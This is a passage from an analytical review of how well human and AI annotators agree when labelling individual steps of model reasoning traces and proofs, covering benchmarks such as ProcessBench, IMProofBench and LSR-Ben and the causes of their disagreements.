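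*AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers AI agents that use tools to complete tasks. Two experts independently labelled each sequence of actions and agreed on 89.1 percent of steps, with a kappa of .767. They also saw suggestions from language models, but the final human labels matched those of three reference models only 66.9 to 72.1 percent of the time. The researchers conclude from this that the suggestions did not fundamentally bias the experts. That is reasonable, but the suggestions could still have affected the steps on which the experts were unsure, which matter most for measuring disagreement.

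The table below sets out the figures from 2025 and 2026, along with what annotators had to match on in each case.

| Source | Material | What annotators had to match on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Logic puzzles | One of five categories for each sentence | 90.7% |
| *AgentProcessBench* | Agents using tools | Verdict on each step | 89.1%, kappa .767 |
| *MedPRMBench* | Medical cases | Error or no error in each step | Kappa .691 |
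| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | Physics | Whether the solution has an error | 85.9% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot | Physics | Exact position of the first false step | 43.4% |

### Which factors move agreement

Explicit rules seem to make the largest difference. The lowest alpha in BIG-Bench Mistake, .979 for sorting, means that pairs of annotators disagreed at most 2.1 percent of the time. If the researchers compared the position of the first mistake, three annotators would have been unanimous on about 97 percent of the sorting traces. ProcessBench's doctoral-level experts were unanimous on only 67 percent of the flawed grade-school solutions, even after the team had discarded the most disputed cases. The mathematics was surely not too hard for them. But a solution to a word problem can go wrong in the reading, in the setup or in the sentence that first puts the mistake into numbers,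 so annotators have more steps to choose from than when they check a sorted list.

Agreement also falls as problems get harder, though other things in ProcessBench change along with difficulty. Solutions to harder problems are usually longer, which gives annotators more steps to choose from. Length can't be the whole explanation, because flawed Omni-MATH solutions produce less agreement than flawed OlympiadBench ones despite being slightly shorter on average (8.6 steps against 8.9). Flawed solutions also reach the right final answer more often in Omni-MATH (259 of 759) than in GSM8K (7 of 207). Uesato and colleagues suggested that mistakes are harder to judge when the answer is right, which could account for part of the fall in agreement.

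*MathDebugger* allows a check on the effect of difficulty because its annotators applied the same labels to questions and answers built from both GSM8K and MATH problems. The higher kappas on simple items in the previous section come from the GSM8K material. Agreement on the type of flaw in a question also ranged from .88, for missing conditions in simple questions, to .69, for contradictions in challenging ones. The researchers attribute the lowest values to real ambiguity about the boundaries between categories. They measured agreement on whole questions and answers, so the results support an effect of difficulty but don't show how large it is for single steps.

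Annotators agreed almost perfectly on the human-labelled traces in BIG-Bench Mistake, even though about 88 percent of them contain an error. In ProcessBench and the physics pilot, disagreement arose when annotators had to decide which step first went wrong. An error confined to a single line is easy to agree on, but when a doubtful assumption in step 2 produces a false equation in step 4, two careful annotators may reasonably choose different steps.

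Agreement probably also depends on what counts as an error. For the flawed GSM8K solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the same method of counting pairs gives 74 to 78 percent agreement, compared with the 92 percent that Uesato and colleagues found on grade-school problems. Uesato and colleagues asked only for major mistakes and removed annotators with low agreement. Zheng and colleagues counted any error, including a missing justification, so the labels depended more on how much each annotator thought a solution needed to explain.

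## Agreement on whether a step is justified, relevant or useful

In one math problem, a concert ticket costs $40, with a 5 percent discount on each ticket after the tenth. Mr. Doe buys 10 tickets and Mr. Benson buys 12, and the task is to find what Mr. Benson pays. One solution starts by calculating that Mr. Doe paid $400, which is correct but not needed for the answer.

In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), the same annotators judged both the relevance and the accuracy of reasoning steps. Because the people and the steps stay the same, this is a good way to test whether agreement falls when the question changes from whether a step is false to whether it is good reasoning.

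Eight annotators judged reasoning that Falcon, an open language model, had written for grade-school mathematics, common-sense questions and puzzles about whether a coin ends up heads. They answered four questions about each step:

- Is all the arithmetic correct, regardless of how the solution uses it?
- Is the step consistent with itself, the problem and the earlier steps?
- Does it add information that is relevant to solving the problem?
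- Is there any issue with the reasoning at all?

Agreement varied widely from one pair of annotators to another on all four questions, even the one about arithmetic. The researchers suggest that people have different reasoning styles, and compare this with evidence that people's backgrounds affect what they label as toxic. That is plausible for relevance but doubtful for arithmetic, where the right answer doesn't depend on reasoning style. Annotators may instead have differed on how to answer the arithmetic question when a step contained no arithmetic, as is probably true of most steps in the common-sense and coin puzzles. The study therefore doesn't establish that relevance is harder to agree on than accuracy, but it does show that annotators can disagree even on a simple question.

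### Three questions about the same traces

Agreement did follow the expected pattern in *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta. They collected traces that models wrote for multiple-choice questions on history, government and world facts in six languages, translated them into English where necessary, and removed the final answers. Two annotators read each batch. For each trace, they chose the answer that the remaining text supported, or marked it inconclusive, and judged whether the trace was coherent and contained enough information.

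The last column of the table is the chance agreement implied by the two published figures, using the rearranged kappa formula from earlier.

| Question | Percent agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer does the trace support? | 80 | .7 | about 33% |
| Does it contain enough information? | 79 | .53 | about 55% |
| Is it logically coherent? | 69.7 | .39 | about 50% |

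The drop in kappa from the first question to the second comes almost entirely from the correction for chance. Annotators agreed about equally often on both, but the first question offered five answers, so they were less likely to match by chance. On coherence, raw agreement also fell. However, Ovalle and colleagues collected only 72 annotations. If each trace had two readings, there were 36 traces, and the gap in raw agreement between coherence and sufficiency is about three traces.

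One of the paper's examples shows why such judgments can differ. A model asked where population growth has been fastest picks Africa because it is consistently cited as the region with the highest rate. The claim is true, but Ovalle and colleagues class it as unsupported because the trace gives no data and their definition of an unsupported claim covers appeals to common knowledge. A reader without that definition could reasonably accept the step, since most people who know the subject would not ask for a source.

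### Graded proofs

In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians wrote research-level questions and graded the proofs that models produced. Graders gave each solution 0 to 3 points for overall progress and answered eight yes-or-no questions about it. To check reliability, several people independently graded solutions to 43 of the research-level questions, producing 144 pairs of gradings.

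The two graders gave the same progress score in 81 of 144 pairs (56.2 percent), scores one point apart in 48 and scores further apart in 15. The paper's main text describes agreement on the score as high, at about 90 percent, but this counts scores within one point of each other (89.6 percent). That is a generous standard on a four-point scale, because two people choosing scores at random, using each equally often, would meet it 62.5 percent of the time. One point can also be the difference between major progress and a complete solution.

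| Criterion | What the grader had to decide | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | Whether the final answer is right | 93.7 |
| Problem understanding | Whether the model identified what it had to prove or calculate | 81.5 |
| Useful progress | Whether the solution would help someone learning the topic | 75.9 |
| Hallucinated facts | Whether it cites theorems, papers or results that do not exist | 74.4 |
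| Conceptual error | Whether it misunderstands a mathematical concept | 74.0 |
| Calculation error | Whether it contains a mistake in arithmetic or algebra | 70.4 |
| Mathematical insight | Whether it contains creative or novel ideas | 68.9 |
| Incorrect logic | Whether it contains a flawed step or invalid reasoning | 66.7 |

Schmitt and colleagues attribute the variation to subjectivity, since one mathematician may find something useful or insightful that another does not. This explanation fits the top of the table better than the rest. Graders agreed more often on whether a solution was useful than on whether it contained a calculation error. Agreement averages 71.4 percent on the four questions about mistakes and 75.4 percent on those about understanding, usefulness and insight.

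Correcting for chance would probably widen this gap. Schmitt and colleagues don't report kappa, but if both graders say yes at the same rate, 66.7 percent agreement on incorrect logic means a kappa of at most .33. For usefulness, kappa would be between .43 and .52 if graders said yes for 30 to 70 percent of solutions. For calculation errors, kappa would be below .1 if graders said yes for 20 percent of solutions, and in the benchmark's main results these errors appear in well under 20 percent. These are rough estimates, because the solutions with several graders may have had a different mix of errors.

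Mathematicians might disagree about mistakes because one grader misses a mistake that another notices, since mistakes are hard to spot in a research-level proof, or because they classify the same mistake differently. The grading interface has a space for personal notes, with the example "Matrix errors count as Calculation, Theory errors as Logic". A grader who followed this rule and one who treated a wrong matrix as a logical error would disagree on two questions, even though they had found the same mistake and agreed about the proof.

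The researchers also found that the second grader sometimes marked a solution wrong because he or she didn't know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. The main graders wrote the questions and know the area better, so they would probably make this mistake less often. These figures may therefore understate agreement among specialists. Correctness and acceptability are also hard to separate in advanced mathematics, because a step that relies on a cited theorem looks unjustified to anyone who doesn't know the theorem.

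*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that uses university-level problems. Forty-eight experts graded more than 1,300 proofs by five models on a scale from 0 to 1. Two experts graded each problem independently whenever possible, and a third settled any disagreement. This should make the scores more reliable, but the settled scores don't show whether the first two graders differed, so they can't be compared with the 56.2 percent from IMProofBench.

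On this scale, justification matters most around the pass mark of 0.9. A score of 0.9 is for proofs with minor gaps in the exposition, while 0.75 is for proofs with a sound structure but a few subtle, fatal gaps. Whether a proof passes can therefore depend on whether the grader thinks the writer could easily fill in a missing argument or considers it a fatal gap.

The instructions allowed models to leave out steps that a specialist would find trivial. Gonzalez and colleagues report that graders still often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to skip the core of a derivation, or wrongly assumed that a graph was finite. Assuming finiteness was a mistake, but graders who penalized the use of an advanced theorem were apparently applying a requirement that wasn't in their instructions. Graders were more lenient in complex analysis, where they often accepted unstated steps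 in standard integrals, while some AI judges marked the same proofs down.

### Repeated steps and abandoned ideas

A step can be true and relevant but still waste effort. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software that tracks what a model has established at each point in a long trace and flags steps that go wrong relative to it. For example, in a puzzle about making 24 from the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 3, the model tries (3 × 2) × (3 + 2), gets 30 and rejects it. Three steps later, it tries (2 × 3) × (2 + 3), which the software flags as a repetition.

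Four researchers in language processing read steps that software had flagged, along with the surrounding text, and judged whether the software had named the failure correctly. They confirmed the software's label for 110 of the 176 steps on which they reached a decision (62.5 percent).

| What the software flagged | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A conclusion that earlier results do not permit | 27 of 34 | 79% |
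| New attempts or checks after a correct answer | 33 of 43 | 77% |
| A false verdict when checking or rejecting something | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Repetition | 28 of 44 | 64% |
| Dropping an idea that could still work | 14 of 44 | 32% |

Only one person read each flagged step, so these figures measure agreement between people and software, not how often two people would agree. The software may also be worse at detecting some failures than others. Li and colleagues examined the twelve flagged steps that the first annotator did not confirm, which helps to separate these explanations. The software had misread three of them. The other nine depended on what counts as a failure. In five of those, the model was still finishing its answer, and the annotator saw its expressions of doubt as part of that.

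The figure for dropped ideas is low partly because the text seldom shows whether an idea could still have worked. Annotators could not decide in 11 cases. When the researchers showed them the software's record of the abandoned reasoning and the software's verdict, they settled nine and agreed with the software on seven. Missing information therefore explains some of the indecision, although seeing the verdict may have influenced the annotators.

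The annotators also had a broader idea of repetition than the software, which doesn't count a plain restatement as a failure. Li and colleagues showed one annotator 45 restatements. The annotator called 21 of them repetition, including 16 of the 25 that restated the model's own results but only 5 of the 20 that restated facts given in the puzzle. The annotator seems to have followed a fairly consistent rule that going back to the clues is usually acceptable and repeating one's own conclusions usually isn't. Since only one person took part, it's unclear how many others would apply the same rule.

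### Two AI labellers with the same instructions

The largest fall in agreement comes from a comparison between two AI models. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a process reward model for systems that search a document collection while answering a question. They used QwQ-32B, an open model, to label each step good or bad, then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 relabel a sample of 500 steps using the same rules.

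| Type of step | Steps | Percent agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91.0 | .82 | about 50% |
| Search query | 249 | 77.1 | .52 | about 52% |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56.0 | .12 | about 50% |

The rules partly explain this pattern. An answer is good if it is specific and follows from the retrieved documents. QwQ-32B was also given the correct answer. A reasoning step is good if it extracts useful information from the documents or identifies a concrete gap in what the model knows, and bad if it only restates or repeats something. Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how subjective it is to judge whether a step provides new and useful information.

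With only 50 reasoning steps in the sample, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below 0 to about .4, a range entirely below the .52 for search queries. Much of the disagreement may come from one model being stricter than the other. In the full training data, QwQ-32B rejected 73.7 percent of reasoning steps. If it rejected the same share of these 50, the published figures imply that Claude rejected only about half, and that about 17 of the 22 disagreements were steps that QwQ-32B rejected and Claude accepted. Claude was slightly stricter on the sample as a whole, so QwQ-32B's greater strictness would be specific to reasoning steps.

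None of this measures agreement between people. The research team did label 50 traces by hand, and their step labels matched those of the AI model QwQ-32B 84 percent of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance or broken down by type of step. It is reassuring about the labels overall, but it is weak evidence about the labels for reasoning steps, which make up only 0.5 percent of the training data.

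### Rare labels and vague instructions

A low kappa on these questions doesn't necessarily mean that annotators have different views of good reasoning, because kappa can also be low when one label is rare. One label was rare in Uesato and colleagues' traces with a right answer, where kappa was .34. Rarity doesn't explain the .39 for coherence or the .12 for reasoning steps, because chance agreement was only about 50 percent and raw agreement was low too. In IMProofBench, this caution applies more to calculation errors than to usefulness.

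Vague instructions are harder to rule out as a cause of disagreement. The instructions in *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* say that restating information from the problem can be relevant or irrelevant, and leave annotators to decide. Schmitt and colleagues' graders could each set their own boundary between types of error. Better definitions could probably remove some of the disagreement in both studies.

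Better definitions may only partly improve agreement, though. The 2024 study had already clarified its guidelines after a pilot, and agreement still varied widely. Kim and colleagues' rules tell the labeller to treat a step as bad by default and to reject any step that adds no information, yet the two models agreed on little more than half of the reasoning steps. The rules rely on words such as "useful", and applying those words takes the same kind of judgment that the rules are meant to guide.

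Gonzalez and colleagues tested how instructions affect an AI judge. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro either a rubric for experts or a stricter one that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. Its scores correlated with the human scores at .69 under the expert rubric and .67 under the stricter one. This suggests that the wording made little difference to the model, but people may respond more to such changes.

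Li and colleagues had a similar problem with the language model that classifies steps for their software. It sometimes confused restated facts with new inferences, and adding more rules and examples to its prompt didn't help. They didn't try a larger model or train this one for the task, so the confusion may come from the model rather than the distinction. But the annotator in their repetition test drew a similar distinction differently from the software.

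## Disagreement caused by annotators' mistakes

An annotator who misses a dropped minus sign or clicks the wrong label creates a disagreement that has nothing to do with standards of reasoning. Such disagreements tend to come from a small number of unreliable annotators, and they are less common when annotators know more or have a solution to compare with. Annotators also usually withdraw a mistaken label once they see the reason against it. These signs help researchers recognise mistakes, but none is conclusive, because an annotator with an unusual but consistent standard can produce some of the same patterns.

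### Removing unreliable annotators

Uesato and colleagues screened their annotators twice. To qualify, a candidate had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and 21 of 91 candidates passed. The researchers then compared annotators on the training problems that two people had labelled, and removed the four whose agreement rate was below 75 percent. When they checked the disagreements by hand, they found that these four had typically made errors. The dataset shrank by about 21 percent, from 675 problems to 530, though some of the lost problems may be ones that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which the researchers also dropped.

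The published figures suggest that roughly two-thirds or more of all disagreements involved one of the four removed annotators. This estimate assumes that the four did 21 percent of the double labelling and that the researchers paired people at random. About 62 percent of pairs (0.79²) would then have included only annotators who stayed, and those pairs agreed 92 percent of the time. The other 38 percent of pairs agreed at most about 75 percent of the time, so overall agreement before the removals would have been no higher than about 86 percent.

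Losing a fifth of the data may be worthwhile, because some reward models are very sensitive to label noise. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* includes a label-flipping experiment that varied both the share of examples with noisy labels and the chance that each step's label in those examples was flipped. A careless annotator similarly mislabels many steps in a limited share of the traces.

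Screening did not remove every mistake. Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen traces that reached the right answer but that annotators had marked as faulty. One contains the objection to an empty line, which the researchers reject. In another, Carl buys 60 cookies at $0.10 each and the model correctly calculates that he spent $6, but the annotator marked this step as the first mistake. The only visible flaw is the model's calculator entry, which reads .1000000000000002 instead of .1. Some annotators would withdraw that label if a colleague questioned it, and others might insist on it.

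### Skill and reference solutions

Zheng and colleagues gave the ProcessBench annotators reference solutions because hesitation was hurting the speed and quality of the labelling. They don't report agreement before and after the change, so its effect on agreement is unknown. Disagreement was still common afterward, as the first three experts were unanimous on only about half of the flawed Olympiad-level solutions.

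ProcessBench allows one check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, since a solution with a wrong final answer should contain an error. Annotators rarely labeled such a solution as error-free, and when they did, it was mostly on Olympiad-level problems. That is reassuring, but the check is easy to pass. Annotators had the reference answer, so they could tell which solutions had to contain an error, and a wrong label stood only if three people voted for it. Solutions with the right final answer can't be checked this way, and annotators are probably more likely to miss errors in them.

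A reference solution can also raise agreement without removing mistakes. If every annotator compares the trace with the same solution, they may all reject the same valid alternative. So if agreement rises after annotators receive a reference, someone still has to check whether the labels became more accurate.

Gaps in annotators' knowledge cause similar noise. The IMProofBench graders who rejected a proof because they didn't know a theorem it cited would presumably change their verdict if they saw the theorem, so it would be a mistake to count their rejection as a disagreement about how much justification a proof needs.

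### Letting annotators argue

In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let annotators revise their labels. The dataset contains 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems rather than mathematics problems. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution and explained what was wrong with it. If they didn't all agree, each saw the conflicting labels and the reasons for them, and could accept a colleague's label or argue against it. If they still disagreed, they read one another's rebuttals and decided again. The researchers discarded about 15 percent of the solutions, either because all three annotators still gave different labels or because the final answer was wrong but no step was labelled wrong.

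Sun and colleagues report that the annotators were unanimous on 76.4 percent of the solutions that were kept and split two to one on the other 23.6 percent. These totals don't match the figures for the nine separate fields, which are nearly equal in size and average about 81 percent unanimous, so at least one of the published numbers is wrong. About a fifth to a quarter of the kept solutions still had a dissenter after two rounds of argument. The annotators fully agreed on roughly two-thirds of all the solutions they labelled, including the discarded ones.

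Sun and colleagues take the high share of unanimous labels as a sign that the discussion worked. It may well have, but they don't publish how often annotators agreed beforehand, so readers can't work out how many disagreements it resolved.

The remaining splits were more common on flawed solutions than on correct ones:

| Field | Still split two to one, flawed solutions | Still split two to one, correct solutions |
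|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20.1% | 6.6% |
| Abductive reasoning (finding the cause of an observation) | 29.0% | 8.9% |
| Mixed logical reasoning | 36.5% | 19.5% |

In each of these splits, one annotator had read the case against their label and kept it. Simple slips should rarely remain after that, so most of these splits probably have some other cause. But a stubborn annotator could still keep a label that is plainly wrong, and in some cases the dissenter may have been right and the two colleagues wrong.

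### Asking annotators to judge each other's reasons

The LSR-Ben procedure pushes annotators towards a single label, whereas the one in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) allows several labels to stand. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, 1,933 explanations in all. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

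In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text doesn't give a maximum price, and all four later accepted their explanations. One chose entailment, but everyone later rejected the explanation, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth chose contradiction because the text mentions 5 or 6 cents and not $5, but rejected this explanation in the second round. Contradiction therefore counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense.

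In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators stood by 88.6 percent of their own explanations. Keeping only these raises alpha from .35 to .50, so mistakes account for part of the disagreement. Much of it remains, with an average of 1.5 different labels per pair. Keeping only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted gives an alpha of .69, but part of that increase comes from the filter itself, which removes the labels that other annotators dispute. All 500 pairs came from material on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the share of errors may be different in ordinary data.

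In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) sorted disagreements into more categories. Three annotators answered a series of questions about each potentially toxic Reddit comment to describe what it implied. For 47 English comments, they then reviewed their answers alongside their colleagues', corrected their own errors and classified the other disagreements. A disagreement was orthogonal if the different answers were all correct at once, subjective if they came from different but valid readings of the comment, and disjunct if the annotators couldn't reduce it to any other category.

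The share of disagreements caused by errors depended on the question. For 45 percent of the comments, annotators had originally disagreed about whether the implied claim was positive, neutral or negative, and errors explained nearly half of those cases. For 62 percent, they had disagreed about the type of claim, for example whether it concerned someone's behaviour or someone's nature. Errors explained less than a fifth of those cases, and orthogonal answers were about twice as common as errors. On every question, at least 72 percent of comments showed no real disagreement once the researchers had set aside errors and orthogonal answers. The remaining disagreement was mostly subjective. Schouten and colleagues included only comments on which the annotators had already agreed about the basic questions, such as whether the comment was toxic, so the results exclude some of the most serious disagreements.

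Neither study tested mathematical steps. The method would probably work well for correctness labels, because a colleague can usually settle the disagreement by pointing to the wrong number. It might resolve fewer disagreements about usefulness. If one annotator writes that a step only repeats a clue and another writes that the reminder helps the reader, both can still accept their own explanations.

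### Deference and consistent dissent

A withdrawn label is good evidence of a mistake only if the annotator changed it because of the reason given. People also back down because others outnumber them or seem more confident. Weber-Genzel and colleagues hid the names to reduce this pressure, but annotators could still see how many explanations supported each label. The ToxiREX annotators saw their colleagues' choices and settled some classifications by discussion. Sun and colleagues paid about $2 per solution, so an annotator who wanted to move on may have found it easier to concede than to write a rebuttal. All three procedures may therefore overstate the share of disagreement that comes from mistakes. They may also understate it, because some people dislike admitting an error.

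Removing annotators with low agreement has a different weakness, because it can exclude someone who applies an unusual standard without error. Suppose one annotator treats every unstated assumption as a major mistake and his colleagues don't. If 30 percent of solutions contain an unstated assumption and no other mistake, he can agree with his colleagues at most 70 percent of the time, so DeepMind's 75 percent rule would exclude him.

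Most of DeepMind's annotators had either clearly high or clearly low agreement rates. A careless minority would produce this pattern, but so would a minority that shared a stricter standard. The inspection by hand is better evidence that the four annotators were careless, but the word "typically" allows for exceptions, and the inspectors belonged to the team whose judgments had set the qualification test.

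An annotator who consistently disagrees with the others should keep rejecting the same kind of step, and should give the same label when the same step comes back a month later, whereas a careless annotator often won't. The two rounds in VariErr can show whether an annotator was consistent over time, but DeepMind's duplicate labels can't, because they came from different people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalyses the VariErr rounds with a statistical framework that separates how difficult each item is from stable differences between annotators. Before removing an annotator, a developer could have each annotator relabel a few dozen old traces and read the disputed steps side by side.

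### Checking human labels with strong models

Language models can now find errors that human graders missed. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had models check Olympiad-level proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions. In their main method, a model checks the whole proof and then progressively smaller parts, and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. The researchers then read cases in which a model had rejected a proof with full marks, and sorted the objections into critical (a real error or a gap that is hard to fill), minor (a typo or something easy to repair) and nonsense (the model's misunderstanding).

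| Model | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

A model's rejection is weak evidence of a grader's mistake until someone has checked the objection. Eight of ten objections from Gemini 3 Pro identified a real mistake in the human grade, compared with one of twenty from the small Qwen model. GPT-5, though much stronger than the Qwen model, raised as many minor objections as critical ones. Huang and colleagues accept that whether a minor objection should count depends on subjective criteria, so minor objections aren't evidence that the grader made a mistake.

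The review also allows a rough estimate of how often the graders missed a critical error. On the full benchmark, GPT-5-mini rejected 15 percent of the proofs that had received full marks. Half of the twenty rejections that the researchers read exposed a critical error. If those twenty are typical, about 7 or 8 percent of the full-mark proofs contain one. With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be 4 or 10 percent, and it would be higher if the model missed errors too.

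Huang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are no longer reliable for testing the strongest models. Their evidence supports this, but it is thin. They read 70 rejections and classified the objections themselves, while arguing that flawed labels made their method look worse than it is. They didn't review proofs that a grader had rejected and a model had accepted, because they assumed that the model had usually just missed the error, so the audit would miss cases where a grader had wrongly marked a proof down. The labels are also for whole proofs, not steps.

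Other recent checks start with machine-made step labels. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, automatically labelled steps in reasoning about software tests by measuring how often a model succeeded when it continued from each step. A second language model then judged every step, and the researchers kept only the traces on which the two sets of labels matched throughout. This filter removes disputed traces without determining which label was right. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, two models from different companies first label each step, and whether they agree determines what kind of human review the example gets. The researchers chose dissimilar models to make shared errors less likely. However, if reviewers look less closely at examples on which the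 models agree, a mistake that both models make could easily go unnoticed.

Neither project measures how often people mislabel steps. A more direct test would be to send the critical objections from the proof audit back to the original graders. A grader who withdrew a mark in response would confirm that it had been a mistake. If some graders defended their marks, the disagreement in those cases would be about how complete a proof has to be.

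## Disagreement caused by unclear steps and instructions

Careful annotators can also label a step differently when the step, or the instruction for judging it, has more than one reasonable reading. In one trace that Uesato and colleagues print, for example, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week but sells only 20, 15, 12 and 18, and the model has to work out how far short he fell. It writes 120 − 20 − 15 − 12 − 18 on one line and 120 − 55 = 65 on the next, then correctly concludes that Sam sold 65 crates and missed his target by 55.

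An annotator marked the second line as the first mistake, but the line can be read in two ways. If it simplifies the line above it, the annotator is right, because the four sales add up to 65 and the line should read 120 − 65 = 55. If the model had already worked out that 55 crates were missing and was subtracting them to find how many Sam sold, the line is true.

Most ambiguity about steps concerns where a step ends, how to treat valid reasoning that builds on an earlier mistake, whether an abandoned idea counts as an error, or how much a solution may leave out.

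### Where one step ends

Uesato and colleagues split traces at every line break, so blank lines counted as steps and an annotator could mark one as the first mistake. Removing the blank lines before labelling would have prevented this.

Step boundaries also matter when every line has content. If a model makes a doubtful assumption and draws a false conclusion from it in the same step, annotators who disagree about which of the two is the error still mark the same step. If a line break separates the assumption from the conclusion, the same annotators disagree about the position of the first error.

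Zheng and colleagues found that some models used double line breaks so often that they produced many short, incomplete steps, while others packed several pieces of reasoning into one long paragraph. They worried that this would prevent annotators from applying a common standard, so they removed all the line breaks from each solution and asked a language model to insert new ones without changing the text. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. They reported agreement only for the re-divided solutions, so their figures don't show how much this helped. Pandit and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by discarding responses that consisted of a few long, dense steps.

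Yeadon and colleagues note that even when step boundaries were sensible, two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error. Their pilot annotators agreed more often when choosing neighbouring steps counted as a match, but some of that increase is probably due to chance, because accepting more steps makes a random match more likely. The researchers checked for this effect when they later tested AI models on the finished dataset. Without a reference answer, the models' success rate rose by 11 points when neighbouring steps counted, but it would have risen by about 14 points if the models had chosen steps at random. The researchers did not apply the same correction to the human pilot, so the increase in agreement there is weak evidence that unclear boundaries caused the mismatches.

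### One solution under four rules

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 15 pencils, 30 pencils are broken, and a model has to find how many are unbroken. It writes:

1. The total number of pencils is 12 × 15.
2. 12 × 15 = 170.
3. 170 − 30 = 140, so 140 pencils are unbroken.
4. The multiplication was wrong. 12 × 15 = 180, and 180 − 30 = 150.
5. The answer is 150.

Step 2 contains a mistake, step 3 follows validly from it, step 4 corrects it, and step 5 gives the right answer. The table shows the labels annotators would give if they followed each project's rules.

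| Step | DeepMind (Uesato) | PRM800K, phase 2 | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the sum | Correct | Positive or neutral | No separate label | Correct |
| 2. Makes the slip | Incorrect | Negative | Recorded as the first error | Incorrect |
| 3. Reasons from the slip | Incorrect | No label | No label | Incorrect |
| 4. Repairs the slip | Incorrect | No label | No label | Open |
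| 5. Gives the right answer | Incorrect | No label | No label | Depends on step 4 |

Under DeepMind's definition, any step with incorrect information is a major mistake, so step 2 is still a major mistake even though it is repaired later. Step 5 gives the right answer but is labeled "incorrect" because DeepMind's labels record whether all the steps so far are correct. An outcome reward model trained on the same trace would learn that step 5 is correct. Uesato and colleagues point out that, on the last step, the two kinds of label differ only when a trace reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

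In phase 2 of PRM800K, labelling stops at the first error, so nobody judges whether a later step repairs it. This limits how other researchers can use the data. When Zheng and colleagues counted the PRM800K test solutions that could be used to test the ability to find errors, they included only the 90 from phase 1, because the phase 2 solutions all ended at the first error.

ProcessBench gives each solution a single label, the position of its first error. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because they consider the correctness of later steps debatable. If step 2 calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, step 3 may follow valid algebra but use the wrong value. The label records only that the first error is in step 2, so annotators don't have to agree about step 3 or about a later step that corrects the error.

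Hard2Verify does require a label for step 3. Pandit and colleagues told annotators not to use "error carried forward" grading, in which a marker gives credit for valid work that starts from an earlier mistake. In their example, a model claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. The second addition is right, but they count the step as incorrect because it uses the false result. They took this rule from mathematics competitions, where a solution has to be entirely correct to earn full points. A teacher who wants to know whether a student can subtract would reasonably label step 3 correct.

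Their guidelines have no rule for a step that repairs an error. Step 4 seems to qualify as correct, because its calculation is right and follows from step 1 and the problem. But the guidelines also call a step incorrect if it is "based in any way on an incorrect past step", and an annotator could argue that a correction of step 2 is based on step 2. Counting step 4 as correct is the more natural reading, but the researchers' instructions for AI models are harder to reconcile with it, because they define a correct step as one that is logically consistent with all previous steps. Step 4 contradicts steps 2 and 3, so a model that took this definition literally would have to reject the repair. This may rarely have come up in Hard2Verify, since the researchers asked for exam-style proofs, which probably contain fewer corrections than a model's working notes.

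Annotators from all four projects could agree on all the arithmetic, including that 12 × 15 is 180, and still disagree on the labels for steps 3, 4 and 5.

### Traces that correct themselves

Repairs are common in the long traces of newer reasoning models. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested a reasoning model on mathematics problems. Its solutions averaged 6.9 steps on grade-school problems and 25.8 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. Words that signal reflection, such as "rethink", appeared an average of 2.5 times per solution on the grade-school problems and 12 times on the AIME.

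The researchers added two rules for steps that come after an error. A step is incorrect if it builds on the error without correcting it or trying something new, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a new approach without mistakes. In the pencil example, steps 1, 4 and 5 would therefore be correct and steps 2 and 3 incorrect. An annotator following these rules and one following DeepMind's would agree on only three of the five steps, even if they read the solution the same way.

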